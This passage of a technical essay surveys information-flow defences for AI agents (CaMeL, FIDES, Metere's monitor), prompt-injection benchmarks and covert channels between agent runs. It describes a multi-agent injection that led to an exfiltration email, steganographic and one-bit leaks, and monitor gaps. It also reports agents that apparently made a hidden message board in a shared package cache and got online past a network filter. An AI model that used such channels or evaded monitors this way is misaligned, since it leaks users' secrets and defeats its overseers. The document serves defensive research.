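An agent that calls another agent can lose labels, much as a new session does. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The main agent received a request to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a second agent searched the database, and a third sent messages. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

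The first two agents did not act on the hidden instruction because their planners never received it. But the main agent pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the third agent. CaMeL treats an agent's incoming request as trusted, so the third agent's planner followed the instruction as if it came from the user, and the agent sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. In any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can include tool results in the requests they send one another, which is normally the reason for having several agents.

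Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their record of sources and readers when they pass to the next agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several other systems that carry restrictions across tasks or agents, so researchers now widely recognise the problem.

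Branch steering remains possible in multi-CaMeL. Untrusted data can determine which of two prepared instructions an agent sends, passing one bit to the recipient. A plan with 16 prepared instructions could pass four bits each time. Four bits are far too few for a hidden instruction in plain English, but they could be enough for a signal that both sides already understand.

### Exceptions to the rules

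Most practical systems need some way to release information, and a careless exception to the flow rules can undo the guarantee. FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text because the answer carries at most one bit. This makes sense for prompt injection, since an instruction can't fit into one bit, but a one-bit answer may still reveal an entire secret.

Yes-or-no answers can also add up to a longer secret. Under Costa and colleagues' rule for combining types, two such answers together have the same type as one. A policy that accepts them one at a time could therefore accept 128 of them, enough for an encryption key, unless it also keeps a count. GAAP, one of the systems in the survey, keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their tests, so it is unclear how an agent would use them in practice.

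Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a FIDES run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak. In LLMbda, a programmer has to write each exception into the program, where a reviewer can find it. Garby and colleagues also proved that an exception for integrity can't weaken the guarantee for confidentiality. For example, a program may endorse a model's choice of category for a stranger's email. The stranger can then influence which of a few categories the agent uses, but can't use the endorsement to extract a secret.

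CaMeL can ask the user to confirm a flow that violates a policy. How well this protects the user depends on how the question is worded. Dana has just asked the agent to publish the project, and would very likely say yes if asked only whether to publish it. Dana would probably answer differently if told that the project contains a private key.

### Wrong labels, clocks and shared services

All of these guarantees take the labels as given. If nobody marks Dana's configuration file as private, it counts as public, and the key leaks without violating any theorem. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, and acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely, which would make the label too strict rather than too loose. They suggest default labels for unlabeled data. They also say that a system might trust a document after a detector has searched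 it for hidden instructions, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Adam and colleagues assume that something supplies the right policy for each call.

The guarantees don't cover timing either. Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude it, along with the size of network packets. The CaMeL paper discusses a leak in which a program reads a clock, and CaMeL's interpreter doesn't provide one. This prevents the plan from measuring time, but an outside server that receives two requests can still measure the gap between them, which may depend on how long the agent spent on private data.

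Resources without labels are probably the largest gap in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses OpenAI's package cache in these terms. The cache let separate runs exchange messages. It also made network requests for agents that had no direct internet access, so some traffic bypassed the checks. The paper concludes that OpenAI's containment was incomplete, and that the incident does not show containment to be impossible.

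OpenAI could have expressed the separation in labels by making each run the only permitted reader of its own data. An agent's attempt to put a message in a directory name would then have failed the check, because other runs could read the name. This would have worked whatever the agent's motives, since the rule for model answers does not depend on them.

However, the same check would have stopped every package installation, because the agent chooses the package and other runs can see in the cache what it has fetched. OpenAI would have needed an exception for package names, and with 1,000 approved packages each new download could still have carried about 10 bits. A separate cache for each run would have avoided the exception, but OpenAI would have had to download and store the same packages many times.

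## Benchmark trials: how much information-flow control stops and costs

Labels also stop agents from doing some useful work. Researchers measure this loss with benchmarks in which an agent carries out office tasks while exposed to text that an outsider planted to mislead it. The results are fairly good evidence about planted text, but they show very little about agents that leave state for one another.

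### What AgentDojo measures

Most of these trials use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. A typical task is to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. Each attack hides an instruction where an agent would normally find text written by other people. One such instruction is to send the user's calendar to an outside server.

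*AgentDojo* (2024) defines three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Software scores the trials by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards, for example to check whether the agent sent an email or moved money. *Kairos* (2026) reports 97 user tasks and 629 attack pairs, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900. Percentages from different papers may therefore cover different attacks.

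### FIDES with GPT-4o and o1

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the attack they used, the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The table shows completed tasks as a simple average over the four environments, and successful attacks as a count after the researchers corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand.

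| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% | 61% |

Replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES and its checks would have reduced task completion by about 23 percentage points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES with o1 completed 16 points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. They also report that it completed 6.3 points fewer than an ordinary agent when neither had checks. Both figures are correct, but they don't measure the effect of adding protection, because the agents in each comparison either both had checks or both lacked them.

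Better models can recover only some of this loss. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, for example when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. The policies block most such tasks by design. If FIDES completed every other task and none of these, it would complete about 75% of tasks on average. With o1, it already reached the equivalent limit in banking and nearly reached it in Slack.

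The zeros in the table depend on good labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real operator can't label fields this way because they don't know in advance which ones attackers will use.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring also made mistakes. It counted some attacks as successful even though FIDES had blocked the harmful call. It also gave agents credit for lucky guesses, as when one agent recommended the right hotel without being able to see any ratings.

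### CaMeL on newer models

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, using only reports of which versions had succeeded. They tested ten defences on five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-v4 Flash. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28% of the rewritten ones.

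CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Rewording an attack shouldn't get it past CaMeL, because CaMeL doesn't rely on recognising suspicious text. But on four of the five models, it also reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence did. PIGuard and another filter also cut that number, by a quarter to a half.

These are small or inexpensive models, and CaMeL's planning step is demanding because the model must write a whole program before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the penalty from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest they tested. The penalty for today's best models is therefore probably smaller than Ma and colleagues' results suggest.

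Newer models also make a low attack rate easier to achieve. The fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a score near zero on that model is almost no evidence that the defence works.

CaMeL's protection also depends on its settings. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests CaMeL with planted data instead of planted instructions. These attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time in normal mode and never in strict mode, which also tracks the decisions behind each action. The paper cautions that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

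There is less evidence about how much time and how many tokens information-flow control adds. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES's queries to its quarantined model increase both, but they did not optimise the system or report figures. *ToolFence* (2026) describes CaMeL as significantly slower than simple filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

### Label creep

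Much of the lost work comes from label creep, also called label explosion. This example uses the tools and rules from Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. A maintainer of a public software project asks an agent to look at a bug report, check the source code, correct a spelling mistake in the manual and thank the person who reported the bug.

| Call | Label of the agent's context afterwards | Result |
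|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Read a source file | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Correct the manual | Unchanged | Blocked, because the context is untrusted |
| Post "Thanks, we are looking into it" | Unchanged | Blocked, because the context is private |

Neither blocked action would have done harm. The correction has nothing to do with the bug report, and the thank-you note contains nothing from the source file. But the system has to treat both actions as influenced by everything the model read.

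The order of the calls also matters. If the agent had corrected the manual first, the correction would have gone through. Costa and colleagues saw a similar failure in one Slack task, where the agent asked for a list of channels although the user had already named the right one. The list was untrusted, and reading it prevented the agent from finishing the task. They suggest giving planners information about labels and policies to help avoid this kind of failure.

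The table of FIDES results shows that label creep reduces the number of tasks an agent completes when it cannot hide data from its planner. With GPT-4o, policy checks cut this ordinary agent's completed Slack tasks from 93% to 20%.

### Passing on only the labels that mattered

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed dropping the labels of documents that the answer doesn't need. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York, and a search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the answer doesn't have to be labeled untrusted.

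Their system first answers with all the documents. It then checks how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from only the documents with a looser label. Let y be the answer, x the question, C all the documents and C′ the smaller set. The system accepts the looser label if:

- U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

Here U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, and λ is the loss in U the operator will tolerate. If the smaller set passes, the model answers again using only that set, and the system returns the second answer with the looser label.

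Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with two Llama 2 models, which are now very old. In 20 short agent conversations where a looser label was possible, the system found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 conversations with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. The gain was smaller on questions about news articles, where the system correctly loosened the label in 57% of possible cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.

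The system sometimes drops a label it should have kept. In the news test with the smaller model, this happened in 23% of the cases where the system loosened a label. The model then answers again without seeing the excluded documents, so such a mistake can't release a secret from them, though the answer may be worse. The second run also discards anything the model might have hidden in its first answer. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore claim a hard safety guarantee, which seems right for the content of the answer.

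The choice of label can still leak information. Suppose a public calendar lists a product launch for March, and a private memo either confirms this or changes the date to June. A user asks the agent to post the date. If the memo confirms March, the calendar alone supports the answer, and the agent may post it. If the memo changes the date to June, the strict label stays and the system blocks the post. An outsider who knows about the request can infer from the missing post that the memo gives a different date from the calendar.

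Under the usual rule, the agent couldn't post in either case, so its silence would reveal nothing. Permissive labels therefore don't fully meet noninterference, and with two labels they can leak up to one bit per answer. That may be acceptable for a long secret, but not for a yes-or-no secret, which one bit can reveal in full.

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider can also keep the label strict by adding distracting documents. The method needs extra model calls, though not many when there are only two labels.

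### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft now includes a version of FIDES in Agent Framework as an experimental feature for Python. Once a developer turns it on, it combines labels automatically, checks the policy before each tool call and logs blocked calls. By default it also hides untrusted tool results from the main model.

The developer still has to supply the information on which the labels are based. For a tool that reads data, the developer should declare whether the data are trusted and how confidential they are. For a tool that acts, the developer should declare whether it accepts untrusted input and how confidential the data it receives may be. The developer also has to provide a second model to read the hidden text.

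By default, the framework treats results from an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for trust, since an unlabelled web page can't trigger a protected action. But the default fails open for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads passwords, the passwords count as public and the agent may post them.

The framework has three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity. These levels show how sensitive data is but not whose it is. If an agent works for two clients, both clients' files may be private, and a tool that accepts private data would accept either client's files. The original FIDES design can keep the clients' files apart with its sets of permitted readers.

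Microsoft's guide doesn't specify whether text keeps its labels when an agent saves it to memory and a later session reads it. If the labels are lost and the tool that reads the memory declares none, a client's secret would come back labeled public. A developer could test this by saving a private item, reading it back in a new session and checking its label.

The framework can also ask the user to approve a blocked call. The request shows the tool and the label that caused the block, which may not be enough for the user to tell a harmless thank-you note from a leaked password. Before turning on enforcement, a developer can run the system in a mode that only tracks labels to see how much legitimate work it would have blocked.

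### Several sessions, shared caches and cooperating agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams in which a main agent delegates work to others, and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The low average of 0.2% can hide the general weakness that Peters-Gill and colleagues had proved, perhaps because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit it. The researchers also switched off CaMeL's rules about who may receive data, so the trial tested whether outsiders could take over an agent's plan, but not whether those rules prevent leaks.

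In a smaller test, a different attack failed all five times. That is encouraging, but an attack that works 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing five times in a row.

At least one benchmark, TaintBench, includes scenarios that carry information between sessions or agents. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents the benchmark's 400 scenarios and uses them to test whether NeuroTaint detects that information has spread. NeuroTaint missed 13 cases and raised 16 false alarms. In two of the misses, information came back in a later session or through another agent. In three others, the planted text changed what the agent did but left little trace in the words of its final tool call.

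In AgentDojo and the benchmarks built on it, the attacker is an outsider and the agent is assumed to act for the user. The scoring software checks for a particular harmful result in the simulated environment. If an agent finished its task and also signalled a secret through the order of its tool calls, the software would record a completed task and no attack. The simulated environment also doesn't include the provider's prompt cache or response times.

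OpenAI's agents exchanged files through a package cache without any outsider planting instructions, so a perfect AgentDojo score would not have predicted whether they would. A more relevant trial could give one run a random number from 1 to 16, let a second run use the same caches and files, and reward both if the second reports the number. Without a working channel, the second run should be right about 6% of the time.

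## Tests of monitors and audits that limit what remains

An operator can deal with channels that labels miss by removing what runs share, limiting how many hidden bits a message can carry, or checking afterwards what each run left behind. All three can help against bulk leaks, such as the thousands of files that OpenAI's agents exchanged, but a single well-chosen bit is much harder to stop. Suppose again that an accounting firm's agents work for Arden and Birch, and that the one secret worth stealing is whether Arden is under investigation.

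### Separate resources for each run

The firm could give every run its own container, login, prompt cache, package cache and tool server, and discard them all at the end. If a Birch run can't detect anything that an Arden run can change, the secret can't get through, whatever signal an agent chooses. Neither a limit on hidden bits nor an audit can guarantee that.

Separate logins help even if the runs still share a service. Many of OpenAI's research runs used the same Artifactory login, so the login alone couldn't show which agent had written a file.

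Agents still need to install software. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the vendor LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's agents did not need a package cache that fetches software on request. He would have them ask a person or another agent, who would then put the package in a read-only location. That would have kept agents from leaving messages in directory names. But if all runs can see that location, they can tell from each new package that someone asked for it. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing the list of packages before any run starts, but agents would then have to do without any package not on the list.

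Wiping memory causes the larger loss. Judging by the coding trials of Zhang and colleagues, wiping all of it could reduce completed work by nearly a third. Keeping a separate memory for each client would avoid most of that loss, but runs for the same client could still pass messages to one another.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI's first repairs, on July 5 and 6, were too narrow. OpenAI removed the shared login and restricted the types of request that agents could send to Artifactory. This had some effect, since three early attempts to reach outside web addresses through the rebuilt installation failed. But agents could still create directories, and the new message board opened less than three days after the installation came back online.

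On July 20, OpenAI imposed much stricter controls. It required all research runs to use small virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system), initially blocked their outbound network access, and then removed Artifactory from the research environment. This closed the channel through Artifactory, but not any channels through other things the runs shared.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company had removed other shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the standing privileges of its research systems. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Many research workloads were still waiting to move to the stricter environment, and its largest planned training run was on hold. Some of this delay was for better monitoring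 and alignment tests rather than isolation.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an agent got online on September 20 and ran for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. The agent was working on an ordinary search task and used a gap in the network filter to contact an outside chatbot, according to *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and a reviewer responded about three minutes later, but the automatic stop didn't work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

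OpenAI's frontier models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this offline environment and the tests that OpenAI's models ran against it. According to APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), agents that are allowed to collaborate may share only designated resources. Reviewers can therefore treat an exchange through anything else as a violation.

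机器之心 reports that agents in separate virtual machines, with no network and no shared writable files, still passed test data through shared hardware and caches. Most of these channels were slow, and in most tests the researchers had given the agents a route to try or a code to use. The results are therefore evidence that agents can use these channels with help, but not that they would do so unasked.

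A slow channel is still a problem for Arden, whose secret fits in one bit. The firm could run the two clients' agents on separate physical computers, but some would then sit idle while others were busy. Even OpenAI's offline environment keeps some outside connections, because staff need them to run and monitor experiments.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out controls for research, internal use and public release. In research, training has no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These controls are sensible, but blocking the internet does not stop two agents inside the environment from communicating.

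The red-team tests are the best evidence of how well OpenAI's isolation works, because the testers were looking for failures and found some. They used hundreds of billions of tokens, which few agent operators could afford. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, meaning a complete, evidence-based argument that the run is safe, as an aspiration. For covert channels, a useful document would list everything that runs still share and how hard the testers tried to signal through each item.

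### Monitoring and stopping a run

OpenAI also watches for agents that get past these barriers. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

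The system in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds of staff deciding to stop a job. It also halts output if Control Room itself fails, which might have helped in September, when an automatic stop failed.

Most of the delay comes before that decision. If an alert and its review each took the full 30 minutes, agents would have an hour to communicate. On July 8, they posted about 400 messages an hour in the board's first three hours. Even in the last 35 seconds, they could have posted about six messages at the board's average rate, and one of them could have revealed Arden's secret.

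OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate knowing what had happened, and a new incident may look different. The estimate is also about preventing the attack, not stopping the earlier messages on the board. The board opened about 60 hours before agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine, so a warning 24 hours ahead could have come after 36 hours of messages.

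Preliminary tests of Codex's standard instructions have the same limitation. They suggest that the instructions could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside their task by more than 99%, but agents had started both message boards without compromising anything.

METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring when they examined it in July and August. Some could have let hundreds of an agent's recent actions escape the monitor, according to 机器之心. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators did not check the fixes.

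A monitor is most likely to catch a one-bit signal if the agent writes down its plan to send it. Otherwise the monitor may see only an ordinary action, such as saving a report, and the bit may arrive before anyone investigates. Axios reports that outside researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, and that doubt seems justified for one-bit signals.

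### A budget for hidden bits

Metere built a reference monitor, a system that every outgoing message must pass through, to reduce what an agent can hide in messages it has permission to send. Ten stages handle text, most of them in a fixed order, and each can pass a message on, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it.

The early stages standardise the text, for example by removing invisible characters and putting data fields in a fixed order. The next stages scan for passwords and blocks of data too dense to be ordinary prose. Later stages make spacing and wording uniform, and the last ones control when messages leave.

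Standardising messages works like rounding the bill in Lampson's example. If 16 versions of a message look the same to a reader and the monitor converts them all to one, an agent can no longer send four bits by choosing among them.

The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination, which refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates the most bits a suspicious block could hide and subtracts that number from the budget. For example, 100 characters of a common data encoding can carry at most 600 bits. Suppose the firm sets a budget of 1,000 bits that refills by 100 an hour. The first such block leaves 400 bits, so a second one sent straight afterwards would have to wait two hours.

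A budget like this could have greatly slowed the file exchange in July, when agents' files carried roughly a billion bits. At 100 bits an hour for the whole message board, sending that much would have taken more than 1,000 years. If each of the 1,200 agents had that budget to itself, it would have taken less than a year. The operator therefore has to apply one budget across all runs that can reach the same place.

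Metere's text monitor covers outgoing messages, but those agents wrote to a package cache. To cover stored state, an operator would need a similar checkpoint for every write to a shared service.

### Results on fifteen test channels

To test the system, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide random bits in text, images, sound or the timing of messages, along with a receiver for each. Metere then measured the mutual information between the hidden bits and the bits the receiver recovered after the monitor had acted.

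Metere avoids calculating this from the receiver's accuracy alone. A receiver that can only guess might be right 48% of the time in a small test, and the accuracy formula would then give 1 − H(0.48), or about 0.001 bits, for a channel that carries nothing. Metere instead counts how often each hidden value occurs with each recovered value, calculates the mutual information and subtracts a correction for small samples:

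- correction = (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here r and c are the numbers of possible hidden and recovered values, and N is the number of bits tested. For yes-or-no values and 320 test bits, the correction is about 0.002 bits. If the result is negative, Metere reports zero.

With every stage enforced, 14 of the 15 channels fell to zero. Several text stages only log what they find by default, because enforcing them might damage honest messages.

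| Text and timing channels | Information removed by default | Information removed with full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Five that use special characters or the order of fields | 100% | 100% |
| Four that use spacing, punctuation, synonyms or encoded blocks | 0%, but flagged every time | 100% |
| Message timing | Not enforced | 100% |

Metere gives an average reduction of 60.2% for the default settings, across 11 channels. The nine with a published default figure average 55.6%.

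The exception was a channel that uses the overall brightness of images. The monitor can't make all images equally bright without ruining them, so it allows eight brightness levels, which can carry three bits per image. Reducing the number of levels to two still leaves one bit, and a sender that used one bit per image succeeded in sending its message at both settings.

Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the monitor, and Metere chose the tests. The score of 14 out of 15 therefore doesn't mean that the monitor would close 93% of the channels an agent might find. The main text results also come from only 20 trials per channel and setting.

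A measured zero is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to one receiver. Let X be the hidden bit, Z the message that the monitor delivers and Y the receiver's reading of it. Since the receiver works only from Z:

- I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

The measured figure, which Metere calls residual capacity, is only a minimum for the methods tested. A better receiver might recover something from the same message, and bits hidden in a different way might survive better.

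The tests leave out the stage in which a language model rewrites the whole message, because the model's output varies from run to run. They also don't measure the budget's effect separately. Salem and colleagues hid messages in choices about an answer's content. Those messages mostly survived paraphrasing, so they might also survive Metere's rewriting stages.

No budget of this kind would reliably protect Arden because, as Metere acknowledges, an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The firm could remove that choice by having the scaffold send every client a report in the same form on the same day, much as Lampson proposed for bills. But then the agent could not send an urgent warning.

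Full enforcement also disrupts ordinary work. The strongest defence against timing signals delays messages, and other stages may alter a table or block a harmless attachment. Because the scanner deliberately overestimates hidden bits, files with no hidden message also use up the budget. Metere's text results show how much hidden information survives, but not how many useful messages the monitor would spoil.

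### Comparing stored state before and after a run

An audit barely restricts what the agent can do, because it blocks nothing. The reviewer lists every stored item before and after a run, with a checksum (a short code that changes when the contents change), and then sets aside the differences that the transcript explains. If a run changed 40 files, and the transcript explains 12 as edits and 25 as part of a package installation, the reviewer has three left to examine.

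The list should include names, dates and permissions as well as contents. OpenAI's agents put messages in directory names, and a comparison of file contents would have missed them.

The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to Artifactory appeared 22 days before the first message and 36 days before a team noticed the board. A daily comparison that flagged anything agents had uploaded would probably have found it, even if it wasn't a message. This is easier to see in hindsight, because a busy package cache changes with every download and a reviewer would have had to separate the copies Artifactory made itself from the files agents wrote.

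A comparison misses anything that disappears before the second list is made, including notes that two parallel runs exchange and then delete. It also misses timing signals and whatever an outside service stores. A legitimate change can also carry a meaning that the comparison doesn't show. For example, if Arden's agent may save a report under either of two reasonable names, it can use the choice to reveal an investigation, and the comparison will show only the name.

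A record of each item's origin can help. It should show which run wrote the item, what that run had read beforehand and which later runs opened the item. If a run that had read Arden's profile saved a file and a Birch run later opened it, the firm has good reason to investigate, even if it can't interpret the file's name. The record alone doesn't prove that the first agent sent a signal, because the access may have been innocent.

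The scaffold or the storage service has to keep this record, because agents on the July message board could post under any name and a signature in the text is not enough. Agents also shouldn't be able to read or edit the record, or it would become another place to leave messages. The firm pays for the extra storage and the reviewers' time.

### Repeating runs with the store wiped

Neither a comparison nor a record of origin shows whether an item changed what a later agent did. The firm can test this by repeating the same tasks with the store intact and with it wiped. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the store so that one run can't change what the next one finds. The firm should also do the two kinds of run in random order, in case the model or a tool changes during the test.

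Suppose, as an invented example, that agents succeed in 62 of 100 runs with the store and 40 of 100 without it. The overall success rate is 51%, and the usual test for a difference between two rates gives:

- z = (0.62 − 0.40) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 3.1

If the store made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 0.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 8 to 36 percentage points. This is good evidence that something in the store helps, but that something could be a note about running the tests, a cached package or a secret message.

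The firm can narrow this down by changing one part of the store at a time.

| Change | What it would suggest if success fell to about 40% |
|---|---|
| Remove only the notes that agents wrote | The notes are necessary for the benefit |
| Paraphrase those notes | The benefit depends on their exact wording |
| Empty only the package cache | Cached software or other cached data is necessary |

A large drop after paraphrasing would be suspicious if the notes seemed to contain only plain advice. The reviewer would first have to check that the paraphrase preserved every command and file name.

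The store could be harmful even if the original test found no difference. With 100 runs in each group, the test would detect a true improvement from 40% to 45% only about 11% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the firm would need about 1,530 runs in each group. The test also finds only state that is active during the test. The time bomb that Salem and colleagues built was meant to stay inactive until its last mark was in place, so a store missing only that mark might have passed. Wiping local files also doesn't remove information that a provider holds or that a model learned in training.

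Success rates can also miss the harm entirely, because Birch's agent may learn that Arden is under investigation without completing its own tasks more often. For this secret, a better test keeps the store and changes only Arden's status before Arden's agent runs. This is an experimental version of noninterference, under which Birch's results should have the same probabilities either way. Suppose Birch's agent advises against doing business with Arden in 45 of 50 runs when Arden is under investigation and in 25 of 50 when it isn't. The difference gives a z of about 4.4, which is strong evidence that information about Arden's status reached Birch's agent.

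But the firm has to guess which fact and which behaviour to test. If it tried 1,000 harmless combinations and flagged any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, it should expect about 50 false alarms. The z of 3.1 in the first example would still be convincing after a standard correction for 20 tests, but not for 1,000.

The firm should run these tests with simulated tools and made-up client data, so that 200 repetitions don't send 200 real payments and any leak does no harm. The first test also measures how many fewer tasks the firm would complete with a permanent wipe, which in the example is about 22 in every 100.
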